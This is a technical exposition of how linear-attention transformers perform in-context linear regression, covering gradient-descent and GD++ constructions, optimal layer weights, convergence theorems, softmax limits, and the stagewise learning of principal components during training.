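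Von Oswald and colleagues also read $\gamma$ from the weights of looped two-layer models. For contexts of 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples, $\gamma$ was 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029. The layer would multiply a direction with eigenvalue $1/\gamma$ by zero, but in each case $1/\gamma$ was above the largest eigenvalue they found in 10,000 prompts. Each $\gamma$ was also slightly below the value that a rough calculation gave as best for evening out the directions.

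The agreement in outputs was close for every depth they tried, but the agreement in weights was not:

| Trained model | Matching algorithm | Numbers fitted | Average of trained and constructed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | One gradient step | 1 | Same loss |
| One layer, applied twice | Two steps of GD++ | 2 | Same loss |
| One layer, applied ten times | Ten steps of GD++ | 2 | Same loss |
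| Five separate layers | Five steps of GD++ | 10 | Higher loss, except in some runs |

The five-layer model needs its own $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for every layer. Averaging is harder here because one layer can enlarge its outputs and a later layer can shrink them again, while the researchers corrected for scale only within each layer. Averaging may therefore have failed because of this limited correction rather than because the model learned a different algorithm, but the evidence for the five-layer result still comes only from the model's outputs. The model also matched GD++ less closely on inputs far outside the training range.

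### Softmax, normalisation and separate tokens

The agreement also weakened as the models became more like standard transformers. A single layer with one softmax head did not reach the loss of a gradient step with any learning rate or initial weights the researchers tried. Adding a second head removed most of the difference. The off-diagonal entries of $W_K^\top W_Q$ in the two heads were almost equal in size and opposite in sign. When the researchers added the scaled matrices, these entries cancelled and left a nearly diagonal matrix, as in the construction.

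*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes a similar division in softmax layers with several heads. Training separates the heads into a positive and a negative group, which together approximate what the paper calls a debiased gradient descent predictor. The name seems to come from the small-score case, where subtracting one softmax average from another with opposite scores gives a gradient step that uses each example's input minus the context's average input.

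Von Oswald and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy and alignment when they added layer normalisation to linear attention, but the normalised models did better than gradient descent on inputs much larger than those in training.

When $x$ and $y$ arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer model's final loss matched that of one gradient step, not two, and the model took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before its loss fell, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token, as one would expect from a copying layer like the one in Proposition 3. The researchers could train this model only with softmax in the first layer.

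Another experiment used a problem that no linear model can solve, predicting points on a sine curve from ten examples. The trained model passed each token through a multi-layer perceptron and then applied a layer of linear attention. The control had the same perceptron design and initial weights, but used a fixed gradient step instead of the trained attention. The two models reached similar losses and predicted similar curves. The comparison is looser than for linear regression because the predictions are no longer linear in the query, and the alignment measures cover only their values and slopes.

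### Was the match inevitable?

The architecture of a single linear-attention layer does not by itself force a match with gradient descent, because the layer can compute many other functions. With ten input coordinates, 121 entries of the two matrix products affect the prediction, one of them redundant because of the free scale. A gradient step fixes all the others except for the step size. The layer trained on 128 prompts did not align with gradient descent.

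However, the objection is right about a layer trained to nearly the lowest possible loss. The inputs and the task vectors each had the same distribution in every coordinate, so the data favoured no particular direction. The best layer of this kind then treats all directions alike, which makes it a gradient step. The one-layer experiment is therefore good evidence that training finds the best weights for this task, but much weaker evidence that transformers generally tend towards gradient descent.

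Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that in every linear-attention network of this type, whatever its depth or weights, each layer's $y$ slots hold a multiple of the original $y$ minus a linear function of the original $x$. One can therefore always read the coefficients of that function as a regression model that the network updates from layer to layer. This is true even of a network with random weights, so evidence of a learned algorithm has to come from the particular updates that training produces.

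A second objection is that the researchers introduced GD++ after plain gradient descent had failed to match the deeper models, and that GD++ has extra parameters they could tune until the outputs agreed. It also seems suspicious that a supposedly better algorithm appears with two layers but not with one.

A network uses the changed inputs only in its next layer, so $\gamma$ has no effect on the prediction in a one-layer model. It also has no effect in the final layer of a deeper model, so only nine of the ten numbers fitted to the five-layer model can affect its output. Nine is small compared with the model's roughly 2,400 weights. The choice of formula allowed more freedom than the fitted numbers did, and looking for the same formula in other trained weights would test that choice.

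Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer linear-attention models on inputs whose variance differed between directions. They fixed some blocks of the weights at zero but placed no constraints on the matrices that set the gradient steps or those that change the inputs. The matrices that change the inputs approached multiples of the identity, as in GD++. Those that set the gradient steps approached multiples of $\Lambda^{-1}$, the inverse of the input covariance. When all directions have the same variance, this algorithm reduces to plain GD++. The steps also grew from the first layer to the last, which would make sense if the earlier layers had evened out the inputs. A theorem in the same paper connects these weights to points where the gradient of the training loss is zero.

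Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) checked the internal steps in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*. They trained linear attention to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as the case where the block is a single number. They then removed small weights and merged similar ones, which did not hurt performance. One head per layer was enough, and three numbers described each layer. The resulting update is GD++, extended to larger blocks. The average squared difference between its hidden states and the network's stayed below 0.0006 at every layer. The same rule appeared when they split the data between heads or restricted the size of the attention matrices. This is direct evidence that trained networks of this type carry out the algorithm.

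Lutz and colleagues nevertheless reject the name "gradient descent". Training never gives the network any regression coefficients, and they think the network solves the problem mainly by changing the inputs. That change resembles Newton–Schulz iteration, a classical way to invert a matrix by repeated multiplication. The arithmetic is the same under either name, but "gradient descent" describes only half of it.

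In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) find that the optimum for a looped model is preconditioned gradient descent. But they fix the block that would change the inputs at zero, so their result excludes GD++ by assumption.

### Prompts with different amounts of noise

Von Oswald and colleagues used only noiseless regression prompts. Vladymyrov and colleagues gave each prompt its own noise level, which the network had to infer from the examples. The right ridge penalty depends on that level, so the best answer no longer has an obvious formula.

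The models had one to seven layers, with a single head in each, and were trained on prompts with 20 examples in ten dimensions. Some could use full matrices, while others were limited to diagonal ones with the same value for every input coordinate. A diagonal layer can be described by four numbers, which control how strongly the current $x$ and $y$ affect the next $x$ and $y$. GD++ uses two of them, one for the effect of $x$ on $x$ and one for the gradient step.

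A third number rescales the outputs:

$$y_j \leftarrow \Big(1 + \omega \sum_{n} y_n^2\Big)\, y_j$$

When $\omega$ is negative, the layer shrinks the outputs more in prompts where they are large, as they tend to be when there is more noise. Ridge regression does something similar. With 20 examples and inputs of variance 1, its coefficients are roughly $20/(20+\sigma^2)$ times those of least squares, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. This factor is 0.95 when $\sigma = 1$ and 0.44 when $\sigma = 5$.

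The fourth number lets the outputs change the inputs, which has an effect one layer later. In a simplified two-layer calculation, it shrinks the next gradient step in proportion to the squared errors that remain after a least-squares fit to the context. Noisy prompts therefore get smaller steps, which has much the same effect as stopping gradient descent early. The full set of updates also resembles gradient descent with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the earlier ones.

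The extra terms made a large difference. The table shows the excess error over ridge regression that uses the true noise level, for noise levels spread evenly between 0 and 5.

| Layers | GD++ | Diagonal matrices | Full matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.907 |
| 2 | 0.366 | 0.242 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.059 | 0.065 |
| 7 | 0.344 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

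GD++ stops improving after three layers. Its errors across noise levels resemble those of ridge regression with one fixed penalty, which has an excess error of 0.365. Ridge regression that estimates the noise separately for each prompt has an excess error of 0.068, or 0.049 with two more settings tuned to the task. The seven-layer models slightly outperform the tuned version, although they cannot invert a matrix. When the noise-estimating method used gradient descent instead of matrix inversion, it needed about 100 iterations to converge.

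It is less certain which algorithm the full models run. Their weights are mostly diagonal, possibly with a small additional component, and their errors are usually close to those of the diagonal models. But when the noise level was always either 1 or 3, the seven-layer full model had an excess error of 0.010, compared with 0.018 for the diagonal model, and the diagonal models did better at noise levels absent from training. Vladymyrov and colleagues think the two kinds of model are not identical. The four-number account describes the diagonal models exactly but only approximates the full models, for which it lacks a layer-by-layer check like the one Lutz and colleagues ran.

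## Which attention weights minimise the training error

The expected training error of a single layer of linear attention has an exact formula, so we can predict which weights training should find. Three groups derived the minimum of this error at about the same time. Their results explain why von Oswald and colleagues found a gradient step in a trained layer, and they give the error that such a layer cannot avoid.

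### The best single layer

When the unneeded blocks of weights are zero, the layer predicts $\hat y_q = \beta^\top M x_q$, where $M = \sum_i v_i U_i$ is the sum of the heads' contributions. One head with full-sized key and query matrices can produce any $M$, so adding heads cannot lower the minimum training error.

Without noise, the context correlation is $\beta = \hat\Lambda w$, where $\hat\Lambda$ is the covariance of the inputs in the prompt. The error on the query is then $w^\top(I - \hat\Lambda M)x_q$. Averaging its square over task vectors, contexts and queries gives

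$$L(M) = \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda M \Lambda) + \mathrm{tr}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\Lambda^2]\, M \Lambda M^\top\big).$$

This is a quadratic function of $M$ with a single minimum, at $M = \mathbb{E}[\hat\Lambda^2]^{-1}\Lambda$. The average of $\hat\Lambda^2$ is slightly larger than $\Lambda^2$. Squaring $\hat\Lambda$ multiplies every example by every other example and also by itself. The $N(N-1)$ products of two different examples average $\Lambda^2$, but for normally distributed inputs the $N$ products of an example with itself average $2\Lambda^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\Lambda$. Putting these together gives the formula that Zhang, Singh and colleagues derive for the best layer:

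$$\hat y_q = \beta^\top \left(\Lambda + \frac{\Lambda + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda) I}{N}\right)^{-1} x_q .$$

The layer computes $\beta$ from each prompt. The matrix is stored in the weights and depends only on the training distribution and the prompt length. Multiplying $\beta$ by the matrix is one step of preconditioned gradient descent starting from zero.

For infinitely long prompts, the stored matrix would be $\Lambda^{-1}$. The term divided by $N$ accounts for sampling error. In a short prompt, $\hat\Lambda$ differs from $\Lambda$, which makes $\beta$ unreliable, so somewhat smaller coefficients give a lower average error. The table shows the effect for prompts of 31 examples in four dimensions, with the input variances from Zhang, Singh and colleagues' experiments.

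| Input variance along the direction | Inverse variance | Stored multiplier | Share of the direction's contribution to $y$ left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 2.92 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 5.00 | 4.19 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 7.38 | 26% |

The directions with the least variance shrink most, because sampling error from all the directions affects each entry of $\beta$ and distorts it most where the signal is weakest. The term $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)/N$ acts like a ridge penalty, even though the outputs contain no noise.

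The layer also has to use the same stored matrix for every prompt length. Zhang, Singh and colleagues show that if training scores predictions after contexts of different lengths, the average of $1/N$ replaces $1/N$ in the formula. For lengths spread evenly from 1 to 31, this average is 0.13, which corresponds to a prompt of between seven and eight examples. The layer therefore shrinks its predictions too much on long prompts. With four unit-variance inputs, its squared error on a 31-example prompt is 0.86, compared with 0.56 for a layer trained only on that length.

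The prediction is linear in the $D^2$ products of an entry of $\beta$ with an entry of $x_q$, so finding the best $M$ is itself an ordinary least squares problem, with one data point per prompt. Training fits $M$ by least squares across prompts, but the resulting layer only approximates least squares within each prompt.

### The distance from least squares

When the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the stored matrix is $\frac{N}{N+D+1}$ times the identity, and the remaining error is

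$$\frac{D(D+1)}{N+D+1} .$$

With $D = 4$ and $N = 31$, the best layer's error is 0.56, or 14% of the variance of $y$. Least squares has zero error on these noiseless prompts. The best layer's error falls to 1% of the variance only when prompts contain 495 examples.

For two-example prompts with unit-variance inputs, an optimal layer stores 0.4 times the identity. On the two-example prompt from the earlier sections, it turns $\beta = (1,2)$ into coefficients $(0.4, 0.8)$ and predicts 1.2, where least squares predicts 3.

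The cause is that the layer uses a stored matrix instead of computing the inverse covariance from the prompt. Least squares multiplies $\beta = \hat\Lambda w$ by $\hat\Lambda^{-1}$, which gives exactly $w$. The layer's stored matrix cancels $\hat\Lambda$ only approximately. The approximation improves with longer prompts, but better training cannot make it exact.

### Other weights, noisy outputs and nonlinear targets

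The derivation above set several blocks of weights to zero in advance. Ahn and colleagues let every entry of a single head's weight matrices vary and prove that the same formula still gives the lowest possible error.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2024) adds noise to the outputs and gives the inputs unit variance in every direction. The best possible predictor is then ridge regression. The proof first shows that the training error equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's coefficients and the ridge coefficients. The layer cannot compute the ridge coefficients, for the same reason that it cannot compute the least squares coefficients.

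The next step uses symmetry. Rotating all the inputs does not change the distribution of prompts, and neither does reversing the sign of all the outputs. Mahankali and colleagues use this to replace the ridge coefficients in the error formula with $\eta \sum_n y_n x_n$, for a suitable number $\eta$, without changing the gradient at any setting of the weights. The two error formulas therefore differ only by a constant. The layer can produce the new target exactly, so every optimal setting of the weights computes one gradient step. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$, their expression for $\eta$ works out to

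$$\eta = \frac{1}{N + D + 1 + \sigma^2},$$

so noisier prompts call for a smaller step.

The same argument covers nonlinear targets. Mahankali and colleagues let a random function generate the outputs, for example a neural network of any depth with random weights in its first and last layers. As long as the family of functions has the same two symmetries, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression problem, and only the step size may change. A gradient step in the trained weights from the regression experiments is therefore not evidence that the layer has detected a linear task, since a layer trained on a nonlinear task with these symmetries would have the same form.

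The input distribution matters much more. Mahankali and colleagues also use inputs with covariance $\Lambda$, but they draw the task vector with covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$, so every direction contributes equally to $y$. The best preconditioner is then an exact multiple of $\Lambda^{-1}$. Ahn and colleagues give the task vector unit variance in every direction, so low-variance inputs contribute less to $y$ and the formula shrinks them more.

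### Whether training gets there

The error is convex in $M$, but training adjusts $v$ and $U$, whose product is $M$. The error is not convex in $v$ and $U$, and its gradient vanishes when both are zero, so training is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that training finds the weights that minimise the error under certain conditions. Their layer has one head and merges the key and query matrices into one. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as its steps become infinitely small, on an unlimited supply of prompts. At the start of training, $v$ equals a small number $\sigma_0$, $U$ is $\sigma_0$ times a symmetric matrix with norm 1 and no negative eigenvalues, and the other blocks are zero. With four unit-variance inputs and 31 examples, $\sigma_0$ must be below 0.93.

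The proof shows that throughout training from such a start, the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the excess error (the error above the minimum). Training therefore cannot stop before reaching the minimum, and the excess error falls at least exponentially. The guaranteed rate is roughly proportional to $\sigma_0^2$ for small $\sigma_0$, so the guarantee is very weak when the weights start near zero.

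Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also calculate what the finished layer does on prompts of a different length. If the layer trained on $N$ examples per prompt and now reads $N'$, the expected error for unit-variance inputs is

$$D\left[\left(\frac{D+1}{N+D+1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{N}{N+D+1}\right)^2 \frac{D+1}{N'}\right].$$

More examples at test time reduce only the second term. Even on an infinitely long prompt, a layer trained with $N = 31$ and $D = 4$ would shrink its predictions by 14% and still have an error of 0.077, about 2% of the variance of $y$. Least squares would not have this remaining error.

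### Which changes the best layer tolerates

The formula also determines how the layer responds to prompts unlike those in training. The layer stores nothing about a particular $w$, so on long prompts it works for any task vector, even one far larger than those in training, and independent noise in the outputs averages out. If the outputs are a nonlinear function of the inputs, the prediction approaches that of the best linear fit. The query can also come from any distribution, as long as it does not depend on the context inputs.

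A change in the input covariance is different. If every input doubles in size, as in the doubling test described earlier, the layer predicts four times the right answer on long prompts. Its squared error is then nine times the variance of $y$. (A later section covers measurements of such failures in trained networks.)

Training on many different covariances does not fix this in the case that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett analysed, where each prompt has new input variances, drawn independently for each coordinate. They prove that gradient flow again reaches the minimum, but the error there is still large. If the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the prompts are very long, the layer stores one third of the identity. It then gives the right answer only if every variance in the prompt is 3. Averaged over prompts, its error is a third of the variance of $y$, even with unlimited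 examples. The cause is again that the layer stores a single matrix, which can only be a compromise between all the covariances in training.

### Several steps

Repeated steps reduce the dependence on the stored covariance. If every step uses the same preconditioner $A$, the error in the coefficients after $L$ steps is

$$w - \hat w_L = (I - A\hat\Lambda)^L\, w .$$

The prompt's own covariance now enters $L$ times, and the stored matrix only affects how quickly the error shrinks. Suppose the network stored a variance of 1 for some direction and the prompt's variance there is 1.5. One step overshoots by 50%, but after five steps the error is 3%. With enough steps the result approaches least squares, unless the mismatch is so large that the steps diverge.

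Ahn and colleagues extend their analysis to stacks of separate layers, but their conclusions weaken as the model becomes more general. They first allow each layer to change only the $y$ slots, which makes each layer one preconditioned gradient step. For two such layers with symmetric preconditioners and unit-variance inputs, they prove that diagonal preconditioners, which give each coordinate its own step size, attain the lowest error.

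For any number of layers, and a task vector with covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$, they show only that some preconditioners proportional to $\Lambda^{-1}$ make the gradient arbitrarily close to zero. They construct a path that stays within this family of weights and lowers the error as fast as gradient flow would. Since the error cannot fall below zero, the gradient along the path must eventually become tiny. A similar theorem covers layers that also change the inputs, as in GD++.

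Ahn and colleagues prove that the error's gradient can vanish at several points, and such points need not be minima. The evidence that these weights minimise the error comes from training. Besides the three-layer models described earlier, they trained three layers that could not change their inputs, on prompts of 20 examples in five dimensions, with input variances from 0.0625 to 1. The error fell almost to zero. The preconditioners again approached multiples of $\Lambda^{-1}$ and came no closer to the identity, so the layers were not performing plain gradient descent.

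Gatmiry and colleagues get a stronger result for looped models, where preconditioned gradient descent has the lowest error as long as the layer cannot change the inputs. They prove that the best preconditioner approaches $\Lambda^{-1}$ as prompts grow longer. The bounds are very loose. For two loops in four dimensions, the theorem requires about 17 million examples per prompt. But in their experiments with five-dimensional, unit-variance inputs, the preconditioner ended close to the identity even on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions.

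Their proof that training converges covers only unit-variance inputs, and it guarantees only that training gets close to the minimum. They also prove a bound on the looped model's error when the prompt's covariance differs from the training covariance. If the prompt's variance in every direction is above zero and below twice the training value, the bound falls as the number of loops grows, down to a small term caused by the imperfect preconditioner. Doubling all the inputs quadruples the variance, which puts it outside this range.

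Gatmiry and colleagues also ran trained models for more loops than were used in training. Models trained with two or five loops kept improving, both on familiar prompts and on prompts with a different covariance. This supports the claim that the layer carries out a repeatable step, since a layer tuned only to give a good answer after two passes would not be expected to improve with a third.

Another way to take several steps is to let the model write down intermediate results, as language models do in chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) have a layer of linear attention output the coefficients instead of a prediction. Each token has separate slots for an example and for a coefficient vector. Each time the layer runs, it outputs a new coefficient vector, which becomes the last token of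 the prompt for the next run.

Huang and colleagues prove that, without intermediate tokens, the best layer takes one gradient step of size $N/(N+D+1)$, the same size as in the formula above. If the prompt has about as many examples as dimensions, this leaves roughly half the squared error of always predicting zero. With intermediate tokens, the layer can recover the coefficients almost exactly, and they prove that gradient flow can train it to do so. But the training data contain the successive results of real gradient descent, and the layer learns to predict the next one. The theorem therefore shows that a layer can learn gradient descent from worked examples, but it is no evidence that a network would learn that algorithm when the training loss depends only on the final answer, as it does for the looped model.

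### Softmax attention on long prompts

All of these theorems use attention without softmax. Ahn and colleagues extend the analysis slightly by applying ReLU to the attention scores. For unit-variance inputs, and with part of the weights fixed at zero, the best key and query weights are again a multiple of the identity. The multiple is larger (1.48 instead of 0.86 for four dimensions and 31 examples) because ReLU sets about half of the scores to zero.

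For softmax itself there is an exact link to linear attention when the prompt is infinitely long and the inputs are normally distributed. Let $a = Ux_q$, so that the score of example $n$ is $a^\top x_n$. Weighting normally distributed inputs by $e^{a^\top x}$ moves their average from zero to $\Lambda a$ and leaves their spread unchanged. The softmax average of the outputs therefore tends to

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[w^\top x\; e^{a^\top x}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{a^\top x}\big]} = w^\top \Lambda\, U x_q ,$$

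which is also the limit of linear attention, since $\beta$ tends to $\Lambda w$. The approximation $e^s \approx 1 + s$ from the earlier constructions needs small scores, but this result holds for scores of any size. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* uses this limit to carry results about linear attention over to softmax.

How long the prompt must be depends on the scores. If their variance across the examples is $s^2$, the softmax concentrates its weight on a few of them, and the effective number of examples falls from $N$ to about $N e^{-s^2}$. When $U = \Lambda^{-1}$, $s^2$ averages $D$, so in four dimensions about 55 examples are equivalent to one. Smaller scores with a larger value weight avoid this, but then the layer also enlarges the plain average of the outputs, which softmax does not remove. The long-prompt limit therefore does not explain softmax layers on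 the short prompts of most experiments, where von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head did worse than a gradient step.

No theorem here covers a full transformer. For stacks of separate linear layers, Gatmiry and colleagues still list convergence as an open problem. Even for a single linear layer, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove where training ends but little about the path it takes. That path depends on details that do not change the minimum. For example, if the key and query matrices are separate instead of merged, training from small weights can pause at a series of partial solutions before it reaches the same formula.

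## How the number of principal components grows during training

A linear attention layer can reach its lowest training error in stages. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang and colleagues train a layer with separate key and query matrices, starting from very small random weights. The loss alternates between long, almost flat stretches and sudden drops, with one drop for each input dimension. With each drop, the layer begins to use one more eigenvector of the input covariance $\Lambda$, starting with the direction in which the inputs vary most. If training stops early, the layer therefore performs a kind of principal component regression, with one component for each drop so far.

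The level stretches, called plateaus, occur because the weights pass close to saddle points, which are weight settings where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction would still lower the loss.

### A sum over heads

In the simplest case, the key and query matrices of each head have rank one. The block $U_i$ is then the product of two vectors of trained weights, $k_i q_i^\top$, and the prediction becomes

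$$\hat y_q = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\,(\beta^\top k_i)(q_i^\top x_q) .$$

Each head takes the dot product of the context correlation $\beta$ with $k_i$ and of the query input with $q_i$, then multiplies the two results together and scales the product by $v_i$. With four input dimensions, a head has nine trainable numbers. A layer with at least $D$ heads can produce any matrix $M = \sum_i v_i k_i q_i^\top$, so its lowest possible loss is the one in the previous section.

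Suppose that every head in use has its key and query along an eigenvector $e_d$ of $\Lambda$. Then $M = \sum_d c_d\, e_d e_d^\top$, where $c_d$ is the strength with which the layer uses direction $d$. The loss formula from the previous section splits into one term per direction:

$$L = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(\lambda_d - 2\lambda_d^2 c_d + \lambda_d^3\, g_d\, c_d^2\right), \qquad g_d = 1 + \frac{1 + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda_d}{N} .$$

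Here $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the inputs along $e_d$. The factor $g_d$ is slightly above 1 and accounts for sampling error in a prompt of $N$ examples. Each term starts at $\lambda_d$ when $c_d = 0$ and reaches its minimum at $c_d = 1/(\lambda_d g_d)$, which lowers the loss by $\lambda_d / g_d$. The terms do not interact, so learning one direction does not affect the others.

### Sixteen fixed points

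The gradient for a direction vanishes when its strength is right. It also vanishes when every weight that could serve that direction is zero, because the gradient of each weight in a head contains the product of the other two. Each direction can therefore be fully in use or entirely unused, which gives $2^D$ combinations, one for each subset of the eigenvectors. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient vanishes at all of them, under three conditions:

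- The heads together supply the right strength for every direction in the subset, and none for the rest.
- A head with a nonzero $v_i$ has both $k_i$ and $q_i$ within the directions of the subset.
- A head with $v_i = 0$ has at least one of the two vectors there.

Many weight settings satisfy these conditions for the same subset, since heads can swap roles or share a direction. These settings count as one fixed point because they compute the same function.

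With four dimensions, there are sixteen fixed points, where the gradient is zero. At one of them the layer uses no directions and always predicts zero. At another it uses all four and has the lowest possible loss. At the other fourteen it uses only some of the directions. In the example below, a layer that uses only the second and fourth directions has a loss of 0.66, compared with 1 for a layer that predicts zero. Training from small weights doesn't pass near that point, because it passes near only the $D+1$ fixed points where the layer uses no directions, the first, the first two, and so on. With eight dimensions, it passes near nine of the 256 fixed points.

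### How a head grows

The order follows from how fast small heads grow. When all the weights are near zero, the predictions are too, and the error on the query is almost equal to $y_q$ itself. In suitable units of time, gradient flow then changes a head by

$$\dot v = k^\top \Lambda^2 q, \qquad \dot k = v\,\Lambda^2 q, \qquad \dot q = v\,\Lambda^2 k ,$$

where a dot marks the rate of change. The matrix $\Lambda^2$ appears because it is the average of $\beta\, y_q\, x_q^\top$, which measures how well each pair of directions in the context and the query predicts the answer.

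If $v$ is positive, the part of $k$ and $q$ that lies along $e_d$ grows at the rate $v\lambda_d^2$. With variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the rates are in the ratio 16 : 9 : 4 : 1. When the part along the first eigenvector has grown a hundredfold, the part along the second has grown about 13-fold and the part along the fourth by a third. So $k$ and $q$ align with the first eigenvector while they are still small, and align more closely if they start smaller. If $v$ is negative, $k$ and $q$ grow in opposite directions, but the product $v\,k q^\top$ is the same.

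Gradient flow also keeps the differences $\lVert k\rVert^2 - v^2$ and $\lVert q\rVert^2 - v^2$ constant. Both are almost zero at a small start, so the three parts of a head stay about equal in size. A single number $v$ then describes a head that has turned towards $e_d$, with $k = q = v\,e_d$ and strength $c_d = v^3$. The gradient of each part is the product of the other two, $v^2$, times what the layer has yet to learn along this direction, $\lambda_d^2 - \lambda_d^3 g_d v^3$. This gives the growth equation

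$$\dot v = \lambda_d^2 v^2 - \lambda_d^3\, g_d\, v^5 .$$

Growth stops at $v^3 = 1/(\lambda_d g_d)$, the strength that minimises the loss. No general formula gives $v$ as a function of time, but one can solve the equation numerically. While $v$ is small, the second term is negligible and the solution is

$$\frac{1}{v(0)} - \frac{1}{v(t)} = \lambda_d^2\, t, \qquad\text{so the wait is about}\qquad \frac{1}{\lambda_d^2\, v(0)} .$$

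With a starting size of 0.01, the wait is 625 units of time for a variance of 0.4, 1,111 for 0.3, 2,500 for 0.2 and 10,000 for 0.1. The wait is inversely proportional to the square of the variance, so it is 16 times as long for 0.1 as for 0.4.

The same solution explains why the loss stays level and then drops suddenly. The head's first doubling, from 0.01 to 0.02, takes half of the time before the drop, the second takes a quarter, and the third an eighth. The loss depends on $v^3$, so for nearly all of this time the head is too small to affect it.

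All the small heads turn towards the first eigenvector, but usually only one of them grows large along it. For example, if two heads already point that way and start at 0.01 and 0.008, the smaller one has reached only 0.04 when the larger one starts growing rapidly after 625 units of time. The smaller head's strength is then 0.000064, while fitting that direction requires a strength of more than 2. Once the larger head has grown, there is nothing left to learn along the first eigenvector, so the gradient that was enlarging the other head in that direction disappears. The strongest remaining gradient lies along the second eigenvector, so another head turns that way and the process repeats. Any heads left over at the end stay near zero.

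The wait for the second component starts at the first drop and depends on how large the next head has grown by then. That size depends on the random starting weights and on the training up to that point. Successive waits are therefore not simply in the ratio of $1/\lambda_d^2$, and the timing of later drops varies more from run to run.

The order also depends on the tasks. The layer learns high-variance directions first because the task vector has the same variance in every direction. If the task vector's variance differed between directions, the growth rate along $e_d$ would be $\lambda_d^2$ times that variance along $e_d$. A task variance of 20 along the fourth eigenvector would raise its rate from 0.01 to 0.2, above the first eigenvector's 0.16.

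The fixed points are proven, but the path between them rests on an approximation in which one head at a time grows exactly along its eigenvector while the others stay constant. Simulations are needed to check whether real training behaves this way.

### Predicted and simulated plateaus

Once the layer has learned the first $m$ directions, the loss should be

$$L_m = \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda) - \sum_{d=1}^{m} \frac{\lambda_d}{g_d} .$$

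Zhang and colleagues tested this with four heads, four dimensions, 31 examples per prompt and input variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table gives the predicted losses and the final value weight that the growth equation implies for the newest head.

| Directions in use | Loss, 31 examples | Loss, very long prompts | Final value weight of the newest head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | – |
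| First | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.31 |
| First two | 0.38 | 0.3 | 1.43 |
| First three | 0.21 | 0.1 | 1.61 |
| All four | 0.14 | 0 | 1.95 |

For very long prompts, each drop removes the variance of one direction and the loss ends at zero. With 31 examples, sampling error makes the drops smaller and leaves a final loss of 0.14.

In six runs from different random weights, the simulated losses settled at the predicted levels. This is strong evidence for the formula, which contains no fitted numbers. The later plateaus lasted longer, and the timing of the later drops varied more. In the run whose weights were plotted, the value weights closely followed the numerical solutions of the growth equation. Also as predicted, another head's key vector lined up with the next eigenvector of $\Lambda$ at each drop. Checking the weights matters because they can't be inferred from the loss level alone.

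They also scored the layer after every context length from 1 to 31, so the formula uses the average of $1/N$, as in the previous section. The predicted loss levels are 1, 0.73, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.38, and the simulated losses matched these too.

With $m$ rank-one heads, the matrix $M$ has rank at most $m$, and $L_m$ is also the lowest loss that any such matrix can reach. A layer with only two of these heads, for example, could never get below 0.38. The loss can therefore fall below a plateau only when another head grows.

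Plateaus alone are weaker evidence that the layer learns principal components. When Zhang and colleagues set the variances to 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, some runs still paused between learning two directions of equal variance, because the heads had started at different random sizes. Other runs did not pause there. The covariance doesn't favor any direction within such a pair, so the layer can learn one direction at a time even when there is no principal component to learn first.

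### The same sequence from a general theory

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) derives the same sequence from a theory of how networks learn when their initial weights are small. The theory divides a network's units into dormant ones, whose weights are near zero, and active ones. During a plateau in the loss, each dormant unit changes independently in a way that increases its utility, the average product of its output and the network's current error. When a dormant unit becomes large enough to affect the error, it joins the active units, which then adjust together until the loss stops falling. The remaining dormant units repeat the process with the new error.

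Here the units are attention heads. Apart from a factor for the prompt length, the utility of a dormant head after $m$ drops is

$$v\,k^\top\Big(\Lambda^2 - \sum_{d=1}^{m}\lambda_d^2\, e_d e_d^\top\Big)\, q .$$

The subtraction removes every direction that an active head already covers. Among heads with $v^2 + \lVert k\rVert^2 + \lVert q\rVert^2 = 1$, the utility is highest when the three terms are equal and $k$ and $q$ both lie along the next eigenvector, where it equals $\lambda_{m+1}^2/(3\sqrt3)$. There are no other local maxima, so dormant heads turn towards the same eigenvector from almost any starting point.

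After a head becomes active, the loss separates into one term per active head because the eigenvectors are orthogonal. The earlier heads stay fixed while the new one grows to its final strength. The predicted losses match those of Zhang and colleagues apart from a factor of one half in the definition of the loss.

A small head can turn through a large angle before its size visibly affects the loss, which is why alignment comes first. The waiting time of $1/(\lambda_d^2 v)$ found above assumes that the largest dormant head already points in exactly the right direction. Real heads take some time to turn, so Kunin and colleagues present this as an approximate lower bound. In their simulation, a numerical version of the theory that includes the turning closely followed gradient flow.

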